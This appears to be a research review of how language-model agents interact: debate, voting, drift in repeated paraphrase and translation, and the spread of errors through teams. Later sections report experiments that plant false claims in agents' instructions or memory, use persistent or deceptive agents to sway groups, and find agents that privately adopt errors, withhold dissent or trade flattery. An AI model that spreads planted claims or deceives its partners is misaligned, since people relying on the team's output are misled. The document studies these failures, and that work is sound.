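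A model's first output was a poor predictor of how its chains ended. When the task was to take inspiration from the previous text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after one step, but much more toxic by the ninth. A developer who chose between them by testing single replies for toxicity would have picked the more toxic model for a long chain.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but their definition is easy to meet because it counts any slope between −1 and 1. A property whose value changed at random within a limited scale would also gradually lose its connection to the starting value. The differences in attractor strength between tasks are more informative. A single attractor position can also be misleading, since positivity in the Llama 3 chains split into two clusters and the fitted attractor could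 fall between them.

Repeated paraphrasing can also settle into a cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase 1,000 sentences and 300 paragraphs in English and Chinese, feeding each paraphrase back in. The texts came to alternate between two wordings. The researchers measured this by averaging the differences between each version and the one two steps earlier, then subtracting the average from 1, so perfect alternation scores 1. Comparing consecutive versions would instead suggest constant change.

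At each step the program kept the most probable paraphrase. A fixed rule applied to a limited number of possible texts must eventually repeat a text, so the notable result is how short the cycle is. Wang and colleagues attribute it to next-token prediction reinforcing its own output. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of the first sentence, so the starting text still determines the subject after the wording settles, and such cycles are not convergence to a prior.

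### Debates between copies of one model

In a telephone game, speakers don't see the history or reply to anyone. Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in actual conversations, the 20-turn debates described in the first section. The topics ranged from school uniforms to the death penalty, the assigned viewpoints drew on ProCon.org, and each debate opened with a neutral statement of the issue.

In self-play, each model developed its own late style:

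- Claude Haiku, on New Year's resolutions, began by qualifying its partner's arguments and ended by analysing the conversation itself and trying to interrupt its pattern.
- GPT-4o mini, on medical marijuana, moved from discussing regulation to exchanging compliments.
- Nemotron, an Nvidia model, repeated slogans about violent video games word for word.
- GPT-4.1 nano, on phones in schools, produced near-identical paraphrases of a passage about responsible students.
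- Claude Opus moved towards phrases such as "Stillness shared", which recall the "spiritual bliss" conversations that Anthropic reported for an earlier Opus model.

The models moved partly in the same direction. A judge model scored agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average across the debates rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones. Rebuttals fell from about 16% of the argument to 6%. The debaters had instructions to hold opposite views, so this looks like a shared habit of agreeing, in addition to each model's own style.

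Ko and Geiping then measured whether the models' final messages fell into separate regions. They first subtracted each topic's average vector from the vectors of its messages, so that debates about zoos and tax rates could be compared. Then they computed a basin separation score for each model, which is the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own final messages around their average. The table gives this score, along with the ratio of the spread across topics at the last turn to the spread at the first, and the average pull towards a different partner, measured in the mixed-play debates.

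| Model | Basin separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first | Average pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns, self-play only) | 1.84 | 2.59 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
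| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

Ko and Geiping take the eight separation scores, all above one, as evidence that each model has its own region, but the formula guarantees scores above one. Suppose two models both end at the points −1 and 1 on a line. The squared distances between their endpoints are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, and each model's own spread is 1. Both models score 2 although their endpoints are identical.

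The published figures do contain better evidence that the models' endpoints differ. Removing the effect of spread from the scores leaves the squared distance between the centres of two regions. For Claude Haiku and its nearest neighbour, that distance is about as large as Haiku's spread. For Grok 4.1 and Nemotron, it is about a third of their spread. The models therefore have different average endpoints, but some of the regions are wide compared with the gaps between them.

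In the abstract of the conference version, Ko and Geiping describe the endpoints as specific to the model and not to the topic. A clustering test supports the claim that endpoints differ by model. Grouping the final messages by model gave a small positive score of 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1, which random relabelling almost never matched. Grouping them by topic gave a slightly negative score, but the researchers had already subtracted each topic's average, which removes most of what could have grouped messages by topic. The test therefore cannot show that topics matter less than models.

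### Unequal pull between different models

If each model has habits of its own, a debate between two models could end near one, near the other or somewhere else. Ko and Geiping measured this against the self-play endpoints. Let s_A and s_B be the vectors of the two models' final self-play messages on a topic, and m the vector of A's final message when it debates B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

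A pull of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it has moved the whole distance in that direction. For example, if s_A is (0, 0), s_B is (1, 0) and m is (0.4, 0.8), then α is 0.4, and A has also moved 0.8 sideways.

GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, with an average pull of 0.67, and Claude Haiku moved the least, with 0.27. Haiku pulled Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash towards itself much more than they pulled Haiku, with differences of about 0.5. Its advantage over Qwen 3.5 was only 0.04, well within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini, so its ranking as the model that moved the most is based on a single pairing.

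Some of the measured pull would appear even if the models didn't influence each other. If a model's recorded self-play debate happened to end unusually far from the partner's endpoint, its next debate would probably end nearer, whoever the partner was. The formula counts that difference as movement towards the partner. This probably inflates the averages, but it doesn't readily explain why Haiku moved so much less than most of its partners. Running self-play a second time on every topic would show how large the effect is.

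Models also influenced what their partners wrote. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did, and other models did so more often when paired with Haiku than with copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the insight and began to analyse the conversation too. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite spread flattery instead. When GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite debated school uniforms, they ended up trading formulaic praise.

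Across 17 pairs of models, the two models' final messages were on average only 24% closer together than their self-play endpoints. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Models also moved off the line between the two self-play endpoints, by about 0.8 of the distance between them, though most of that movement was ordinary variation between topics.

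Opinions followed a different pattern from style. After each turn, the agents rated their own position on a scale from 1 to 5. In self-play as neutral discussants, models settled at different ratings. Grok 4.1 was more supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku settled below the midpoint. In mixed-play with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. Pairing different models may therefore change a conversation's direction without making its outcome balanced.

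### Whether 20 turns can establish an attractor

Calling a region an attractor requires evidence that conversations reach it from different starts, stay there, and return after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping's strongest evidence is for the first requirement. Models still separated when both agents were neutral discussants, repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions, and a different embedding model gave broadly similar results. But every debate used the same forum-style instructions and the same kind of opening, so the starting points varied less than the 20 topics might suggest.

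Debates on different topics did not always move closer together either. The spread shrank for three models and grew for five. Ko and Geiping conclude that the attractors are broad regions rather than points. The baseline for this comparison is uncertain. Six of the eight models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, so that turn was probably the shared opening statement, and some of the later spread may have appeared as soon as the models began writing in their own words.

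The evidence that conversations remain where they settle is weaker. This study treats the last message as the endpoint. The models' wording became more repetitive as the debates went on, but their average distance from the original topic was still increasing. A conversation's style can settle while its subject keeps changing, and a single endpoint cannot show whether both have settled.

The number of turns a conversation needs to settle depends on the strength of the pull. In the bridge example, almost no trace of the start remains after 20 speakers if messages are 90% reliable, but at 99%, about 38% of the initial distance from the final split remains. Perez and colleagues found that attractor positions estimated from the first ten steps agreed, on visual inspection, with the texts after 50 steps. That is some reason to trust short runs, but their models saw only the latest text, whereas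 a debater rereads the opening at every turn.

None of these experiments disturbed a settled conversation to see whether it would return to the same state. Mixed-play comes close, since a different partner pulls a model away from its usual endpoint. But the partner stays until the end. A direct test would let Claude Haiku draw Gemini Flash into commenting on their conversation, then replace Haiku with a second copy of Gemini Flash and continue for another hundred turns. If Gemini's own habits form an attractor, the commentary should fade.

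## The view that models correct each other's mistakes

In the two-state model, a modest chance of repair at each turn kept errors from accumulating. Some researchers expect models to make such repairs when they discuss their answers. Different models, or separate runs of one model, don't always make the same mistakes. If one agent dates the bridge to 1874 and two others date it to 1847, the agents can tell from the disagreement that at least one of them is wrong, and each can look for the flaw in the others' reasoning. Models can also catch errors they would make themselves, as when GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims in a new conversation. On this view, agents that criticise each other should converge on the better answer.

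### Multi-agent debate

Most studies of this idea use a procedure called multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran it with copies of gpt-3.5-turbo:

1. Each agent receives the same question and answers it separately.
2. A program shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
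3. The program repeats the second step for a set number of rounds. Later versions settle any remaining disagreement by majority vote.

One of their questions describes a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counted 225 gems and the other correctly counted 595. After reading the other agent's solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later, both answered 595.

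With three agents and two rounds, debate scored 82% on arithmetic, compared with 67% for a single agent and 69% for a majority vote among three agents that did not talk to each other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 85%, a single agent 77% and the majority vote 81%. Each test had 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K could be due to chance, though its 13-point lead on arithmetic is less likely to be.

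Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. In a problem about an interrupted download, ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT found the correct answer, 160. A vote can only choose among answers the agents have already given, so cases like this are the best evidence that discussion can correct mistakes that voting can't. But some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better results.

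### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, even though no agent has read another's answer. Voting lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong, so if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. If all five agents always make the same mistakes, voting leaves their accuracy at 70%. Copies of one model often make identical choices.

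A fair test of debate therefore compares it with a vote among the same number of agents. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments about which of two replies is better. In the debates, every agent read all the others' answers. The table gives average accuracy for two small models, first across all seven benchmarks and then without arithmetic.

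| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, all seven | Qwen2.5 7B, without arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 71.1% | 67.6% | 64.7% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

Voting accounts for all of the improvement over a single agent in three of the four columns, and nearly all of it in the fourth. Much of voting's lead with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. When that benchmark is excluded, Qwen does equally well with either method, though Llama still does better with voting. Both models did worse with more rounds of debate.

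Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as dates or multiple-choice selections. If three agents write three different leaflets about the bridge, no version has a majority. Two agents that disagree have no majority either, so two models in an ordinary conversation can correct each other's mistakes only through discussion.

### Why discussion may leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent's belief is its probability of giving the right answer. Each agent keeps a tally of support for each possible answer, and this tally determines its belief. In every round, each agent picks an answer at random, weighted by its tally, then reads the group's answers and adds one to the tally for each answer it reads.

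Suppose that five agents each start with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, a belief of 70%. If four of the five then answer correctly, every tally becomes 11 to 4 and the belief rises to 73%. If only two do, the tally becomes 9 to 6 and the belief falls to 60%. On average 3.5 of the five are right, which gives 10.5 to 4.5, or 70% again. In symbols, where p(t) is the belief after round t:

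expected value of p(t+1), given everything up to round t = p(t)

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since it can rise or fall a long way but has no expected gain. Some debates in this model end with every agent right and others with every agent wrong, but discussion doesn't make agents more accurate on average.

Discussion can even make the final vote less accurate, because agents that have read the same answers no longer make mistakes independently. In the example, the vote is right 83.7% of the time before discussion and 82.6% of the time after one round.

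The proof requires each agent's belief to match, on average, the beliefs of the agents it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. The model also has agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a sound argument persuades no better than a bad one. The optimists dispute this, so the theorem doesn't refute them, but it does show that their case requires right answers to persuade agents more often than wrong ones do.

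The average accuracy of Choi and colleagues' agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Arithmetic looks like an exception, since Qwen's score after five rounds was 67%, well below a single agent's 81%. The researchers then tried to steer debates towards correct answers. When they froze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average rose as high as 84%, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. More practical rules, such as having agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority, improved on ordinary debate but reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% scored by a plain vote.

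### How agreement drowns out dissent

In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analysed debate with a different model, in which agents do more than count. An agent infers what idea lies behind a question, which the researchers call a latent concept, and answers accordingly. Other agents' messages shift this inference:

weight of a concept = its weight given the question alone × the probability of each message if that concept were true, multiplied together

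Suppose the question alone favours the right concept by 10 to 1, and each wrong message is twice as likely under the wrong concept. After three such messages, the odds still favour the right concept, by 10 to 8. A fourth makes them 10 to 16, and the agent switches to the wrong concept. Multiplying the odds this way treats each message as independent evidence, but four copies of a model that learned the same mistake from the same text provide little more evidence than one.

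Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round of debate changes the leading concept falls to zero. As similar messages accumulate, they outweigh both the dissenting messages and the question itself. If some agents share a misconception, each additional agent that has it lowers the debate's expected accuracy. These results are about large groups, so they don't show how strong the effect is among three or five agents. Estornell and Liu's remedies, which include passing on only the messages that differ most from each other, improved debate on four benchmarks.

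In 2026, *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicted a more abrupt change, in which a group adopts a shared bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a critical level.

### Right answers that agents abandon

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell after the debate in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on a test of common sense, though many of the changes were within the margin of error. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. A group with one agent of each model improved from 58% to 63% on the same questions, so mixing models of unequal ability can help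 or hurt.

When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff, but this didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong.

The surplus of right-to-wrong changes can arise when most answers start out right, even if bad arguments are no more persuasive than good ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right and agents change 10% of their answers, whether right or wrong, 8 right answers become wrong and only 2 wrong answers become right. In the two-state model, if each round of debate makes 5% of right answers wrong and corrects 15% of wrong ones, the share of wrong answers after one round falls from 40% to 37% on hard questions but rises from 10% to 13% on easy ones. Debate hurts on the easy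 questions even though agents are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of other agents from the effect of a second attempt. They gave hard mathematics and science questions to groups of ten copies of a small model, then asked the agents to revise their answers after reading either each other's reasoning or only their own previous answer. Debate between agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was no more accurate. In the worst case, agents adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and exposure to only two other agents produced high conformity. In some groups, at least one agent had the right answer but the group voted for a different one. The study covered models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no assigned roles, and larger models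 may conform less.

### When debate beats a vote

On average, debate has little or no advantage over simpler methods. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* that five debate systems did not consistently outperform single-agent methods on nine benchmarks. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly, because the questions that only debate got right were mostly offset by those that only voting got right. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports scores of 54.04% for debate between different models and 52.53% for a simple vote on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, which would make the difference three questions.

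Debate produces more consistent gains when its setup departs from the martingale theorem's assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten initial answers and started the debate from the five that differed most, which made it more likely that at least one was right. They also trained the agents to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take the other agents' scores into account.

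The scores can give right answers more weight. In the tally example, three right answers and two wrong ones would lower an agent's belief from 70% to 67%. If confident agents are right more often, and the right answers count 1.5 each on average and the wrong ones 0.5, the tally becomes 11.5 to 4 and the belief rises to 74%. Zhu and colleagues proved that if confidence correlates with correctness, the expected belief never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises, which makes it a submartingale.

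With both changes, debate beat a majority vote on all eight test sets for both models tested. Qwen2.5 7B scored 93.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8% for a vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On GPQA the corresponding scores were 36.1%, 33.5% and 33.9%. The improved debate had advantages over the vote, since it began with ten candidate answers and its agents had extra training on right and wrong answers. The confidence scores still seem to have helped, because agents trained the same way without them did worse in 15 of 16 comparisons.

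Debate also helped more on harder tests, as expected from the two-state calculation. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of first answers on hard questions, but the correlation between variety and improvement was only 0.07 for one model and 0.02 for the other.

Training agents to make better use of criticism can also make accuracy rise from round to round, but *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows mathematically why the gains fade. Each round adds less than the one before, and the agents' answers grow more alike as they read the same material, which weakens the final vote. Accuracy therefore tends to peak early and can then decline.

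These methods all start from answers the agents wrote separately. In an ordinary conversation between two models, the second model reads the first model's answer before giving its own, so the two answers are much less independent.

### A fact that only one agent has

Some questions need discussion because no agent has enough information to answer alone. Suppose four agents all have a brochure that dates the bridge to 1874, and one of them also has council minutes that describe 1874 as a reopening after repairs. A vote without discussion would probably choose the wrong year. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. According to *Consilience* (2026), Stasser and Titus introduced such tasks in 1985, and a 2012 review found that groups of people spend much more time on facts that everyone has than on facts that only one member has.

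Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, but the facts that only individual agents had were enough to show that the other was better. The agents talked and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it or act on it.

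Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a group can recover from a wrong majority. They asked each agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, for a private one that no other agent would see. Their model has three quantities:

- c is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer.
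- a is how often such an agent's private answer then matches the majority's too.
- γ is the net rate at which openly stated disagreement moves agents to the right answer, after subtracting moves to the wrong one.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents that are right gain ground if (1 − c) × γ is greater than c × a. Discussion can then overturn the majority only if c is below a critical value:

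c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so the group can recover if agents withhold disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If γ is zero or negative, speaking up doesn't help, because the agents that reconsider are no more likely to end up right. The martingale theorem describes the case in which discussion doesn't move the group towards the truth on average.

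Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical value, the less the group gained from discussion compared with a vote. The pattern held on their own hidden-profile tasks and on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, γ was always negative. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the gain, and telling them to value cohesion reduced it. The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers forced agents to always go along with the majority. Forcing them to always state their own answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the others already gave the same answers in public as in private.

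Turning off a model's written reasoning also increased the gain from discussion. Reasoning models spoke up more often, but they more readily changed their private answers to match the majority's, and they mostly shared evidence for their own choice. Although weaker, GPT-4o mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more. The agents could share at most one fact per round and could not argue freely, so fuller discussion might give different results.

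### One liar among four sources

Anthropic's other experiment shows the risk of fixing the hidden-fact failure by making agents trust each other more. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted sources whose reports partly overlapped, and one source lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As that rate increased, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

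In both experiments, one source may contradict the rest. The group with the hidden fact has to accept what that source reports, and the listener has to reject it. Suppose an agent considers option A four times as likely as option B, and one source reports evidence for B. If the agent assumes that its sources are right 95% of the time, the report favours B by 19 to 1, and the agent switches to B at odds of 19 to 4. If it assumes they are right 60% of the time, the report favours B by 1.5 to 1, and the agent stays with A. The more trusting agent would therefore accept both the hidden fact and the lie, and the more sceptical one would reject both.

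Agents therefore need to trust sources to different degrees, based on each source's record, its motives and whether it could know something that the others don't. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this, such as courts that discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so one model can have both abilities. But its success against the liar depended on comparing several overlapping sources. When two models talk alone, a contradiction between them shows that one is wrong but not which one.

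## Do facts survive being passed from model to model?

A model can detect a contradiction between two versions of a fact only if it receives both. An agent in a pipeline often receives only the previous agent's output, so a small change can go undetected.

### One sentence through three handoffs

Suppose a research agent working on the bridge leaflet finds an old letter and writes a one-sentence note about it. Three more agents then handle the note in turn.

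| Agent | Sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The 1874 repairs probably cost £4,300, according to the town treasurer, Edwin Marl. | None: this matches the letter |
| Summariser | The 1874 repairs cost £4,300, according to the town treasurer, Edwin Marl. | "Probably" is missing |
| Writer | The 1874 repairs cost £4,300, according to the town treasurer, Edward Marl. | A commoner name has replaced a rarer one |
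| Editor | After a flood, the town spent £4,300 on repairs in 1874, according to its treasurer, Edward Marl. | The flood is an invention |

Each change has an ordinary cause. Summaries leave out words that seem minor, models tend to write the more likely of two similar names, and adding a reason makes the sentence read better. The last version also says the treasurer reported the flood, though the treasurer never mentioned one.

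A reader of the final sentence cannot tell which parts anyone checked. The figure comes from the letter, the first name is a mistake, and the flood has no source, but all three are in the same confident tone. Asking another model whether the sentence sounds right would not help much, because the changes made it more plausible. Edward is a common name, and floods damage bridges. To separate the accurate parts from the rest, the reader needs the letter or a record of where each claim came from.

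### A hundred round trips through translation

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tracked facts rather than tone and length, which the telephone-game study described earlier had measured. A model translated a short English document into another language and back, then repeated the process on its own output, for 100 round trips. The main test used 450 news stories, book summaries and film scripts, six intermediate languages, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

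Llama repeatedly translated a news story into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the car was worth "up to" £50,000 and was damaged rather than wrecked. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 survived all 100 round trips, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout, so a program that checked only for the number would have missed these errors.

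The researchers scored the texts with a method called FActScore. It splits a text into single claims, and a judge model checks each claim against a reference. In this case, the judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reference was the original document. The score is the share of claims that the reference supports. The editor's sentence about the bridge makes roughly five claims: the year, the cost, the treasurer as the source, his first name and the flood. The letter supports three of them, so the sentence scores 60%. Omissions don't lower the score, so a text that kept one correct claim and lost all the others would score 100%.

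The table gives the average change in score per round trip for the news stories, where a perfect score is 1.

| Intermediate language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These figures are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be average losses over all 100 round trips, because losing 0.038 each time would reduce a perfect score to zero by the 27th. They probably give more weight to the early round trips, when most of the damage happened. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models lost more in languages they had seen less of in training.

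In harder chains, nearly all the facts were lost within ten rounds, and the decline then leveled off. When each round passed through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. If every round had preserved the same share of the remaining facts, about 76%, the score would also have been 0.063 after ten rounds, but it would have been practically zero long before the hundredth.

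Two changes reduced the loss in smaller tests with Llama on 30 news stories. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature near zero, the score fell slightly during the first two round trips through French and then held steady, while at the highest setting tested it kept falling. At low temperatures the wording probably settled, as in the paraphrase cycles described earlier, which preserves the remaining facts but also any errors already made. The other change was a stricter prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail, which preserved more facts than just asking for a translation.

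The models also lost facts when they repeatedly rephrased English text, so the problem isn't specific to translation. But they had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates of loss are weak evidence about current models. They also saw only the latest version of the text at each step, as in the telephone games.

### Details that disappear when branches merge

Newer models still lose details in more realistic work. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents tasks in software engineering and data processing. The researchers planted an exact identifier, such as the name of a data source, and measured how far through the team it travelled unchanged. On average it got 94.0% of the way with Qwen3.5 35B, 80.3% with GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% with Llama 3.1 8B.

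The team's layout mattered about as much as the choice of model. With GPT-4.1 mini, the identifier got 96% to 100% of the way in teams whose agents could message each other directly, but 50% of the way in teams where separate branches of work merged. Per handoff, merging teams lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as simple chains, depending on the model.

Mazumder and colleagues explain this with a team of three agents. One specifies a verified version of a piece of software, another names a different version, and a third combines their work in a set-up file. The file is valid and complete, so a check on whether it works would not detect that the verified version is missing. An agent that merges two inputs can discard a requirement that only one of them contains, much as the groups in Anthropic's test failed to use facts that only one member had.

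### How a mistake becomes an established fact

Many teams keep a shared memory, a store of notes that any agent can search. Suppose that the editor saves the invented flood there:

1. The note reads "Cause of the 1874 repairs: flood damage."
2. An agent that is writing a timeline searches for 1874, finds the note and adds an entry, "1874: flood damages bridge", which it also saves.
3. An agent that is preparing a page for schools finds both notes, takes them for two sources that agree, and writes a third.
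4. A checking agent searches for evidence of a flood and finds three notes.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ingredients of an error cascade, in which one agent's mistake spreads through others that build on it. Agents treat each other's output and retrieved text as premises, repetition makes a claim seem better supported, and the team stores unverified claims and reuses them. For example, three notes can seem to support a claim even though they all come from the same invention.

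Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put a number on the effect of repetition. If a single message containing a false claim persuades an agent with probability β, then

chance of adoption after k such messages = 1 − (1 − β)^k

A value of β = 0.37 best fitted their experiments on teams in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. At that value, one message persuades an agent 37% of the time, and three persuade it 75% of the time. Like Estornell and Liu's model, the formula treats copies of one guess as independent.

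Their full model resembles the two-state model of error and repair, except that the error rate depends on how many other agents already hold the claim. An agent drops the claim with probability δ in each round. If every agent reads m others, a claim that few agents hold will spread when

β × m > δ

Across four team layouts, the fitted δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it. With β at 0.37, the claim would spread even if each agent read only one other agent. These values describe a single planted claim, and Xie and colleagues present the test as a rough guide rather than a calibrated forecast.

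### Planting one false claim in a team

Several research groups have planted a false claim in a team of agents and counted how many adopted it. Xie and colleagues used six popular software packages for building agent teams and put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. Mazumder and colleagues added a false statement to one agent's context, and a judge model marked every later response that endorsed or relied on it.

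In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. They instructed one or three of the copies to keep asserting the same wrong answer. After each round, they also asked the other copies for private answers, as Mansuri and colleagues had.

| Experiment | Where the claim entered | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | One agent's standing instructions | To every agent in five of the six packages |
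| Mazumder and colleagues | One agent's context | To 17.7% to 40.3% of later responses, depending on the model |
| Huang and colleagues | One persistent speaker among ten agents | To 44.8% of the other agents by the end |
| Huang and colleagues | Three persistent speakers among ten agents | To 60.5% of the other agents by the end |

The way the claim arrived probably explains much of the difference. Developers train models to follow standing instructions, and the agents in Xie and colleagues' test were not told that the notice was out of date. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the finished work, although it did in 47% of runs for one combination of package and task. When they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the finished work in at least 85% of runs for most combinations.

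In Huang and colleagues' groups, the wrong answer spread quickly at first. With three persistent speakers, about 80% of the eventual adoption had happened by the fourth round, and adoption levelled off at 31% to 76% of agents, depending on the model. Because those speakers repeated the error in every round, the experiment doesn't show how long a mistake would last if an agent made it only once.

Extra honest agents gave little protection. On the same questions, a persistent speaker won over 45.6% of agents it talked to alone and 39.3% of agents in groups of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. The honest agents seem to have helped spread the error. With three persistent speakers, an agent had a 9% chance of switching to the wrong answer in a given round if no other honest agent had switched, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Some of that increase may come from the questions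 themselves, since agents are probably easier to sway on some questions than on others.

Agents privately gave the wrong answer after 51.6% of their turns but openly endorsed it in only 19.7%, so most of the shift didn't show in the conversation. Mansuri and colleagues had found agents that didn't voice their disagreement with a majority, whereas these agents mostly didn't voice their new agreement. Agents that still had the right answer rejected the wrong one in only 62% of their turns.

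Discussion can spread true and false claims in the same way. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents had to piece together an event from partial evidence. Honest discussion raised the share of groups with a correct majority by 10.8 percentage points. With one deceptive agent, discussion mainly moved undecided groups to a false majority, and the share of groups with a false majority rose by 15.8 points.

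Early agreement may also make a mistake harder to correct. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined the order in which errors appeared in debates. After agents agreed too soon, they later ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. They ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of cases, 2.8 times the comparable rate. Early agreement was also more common after agents ignored evidence, so error-prone models or difficult questions may partly explain both.

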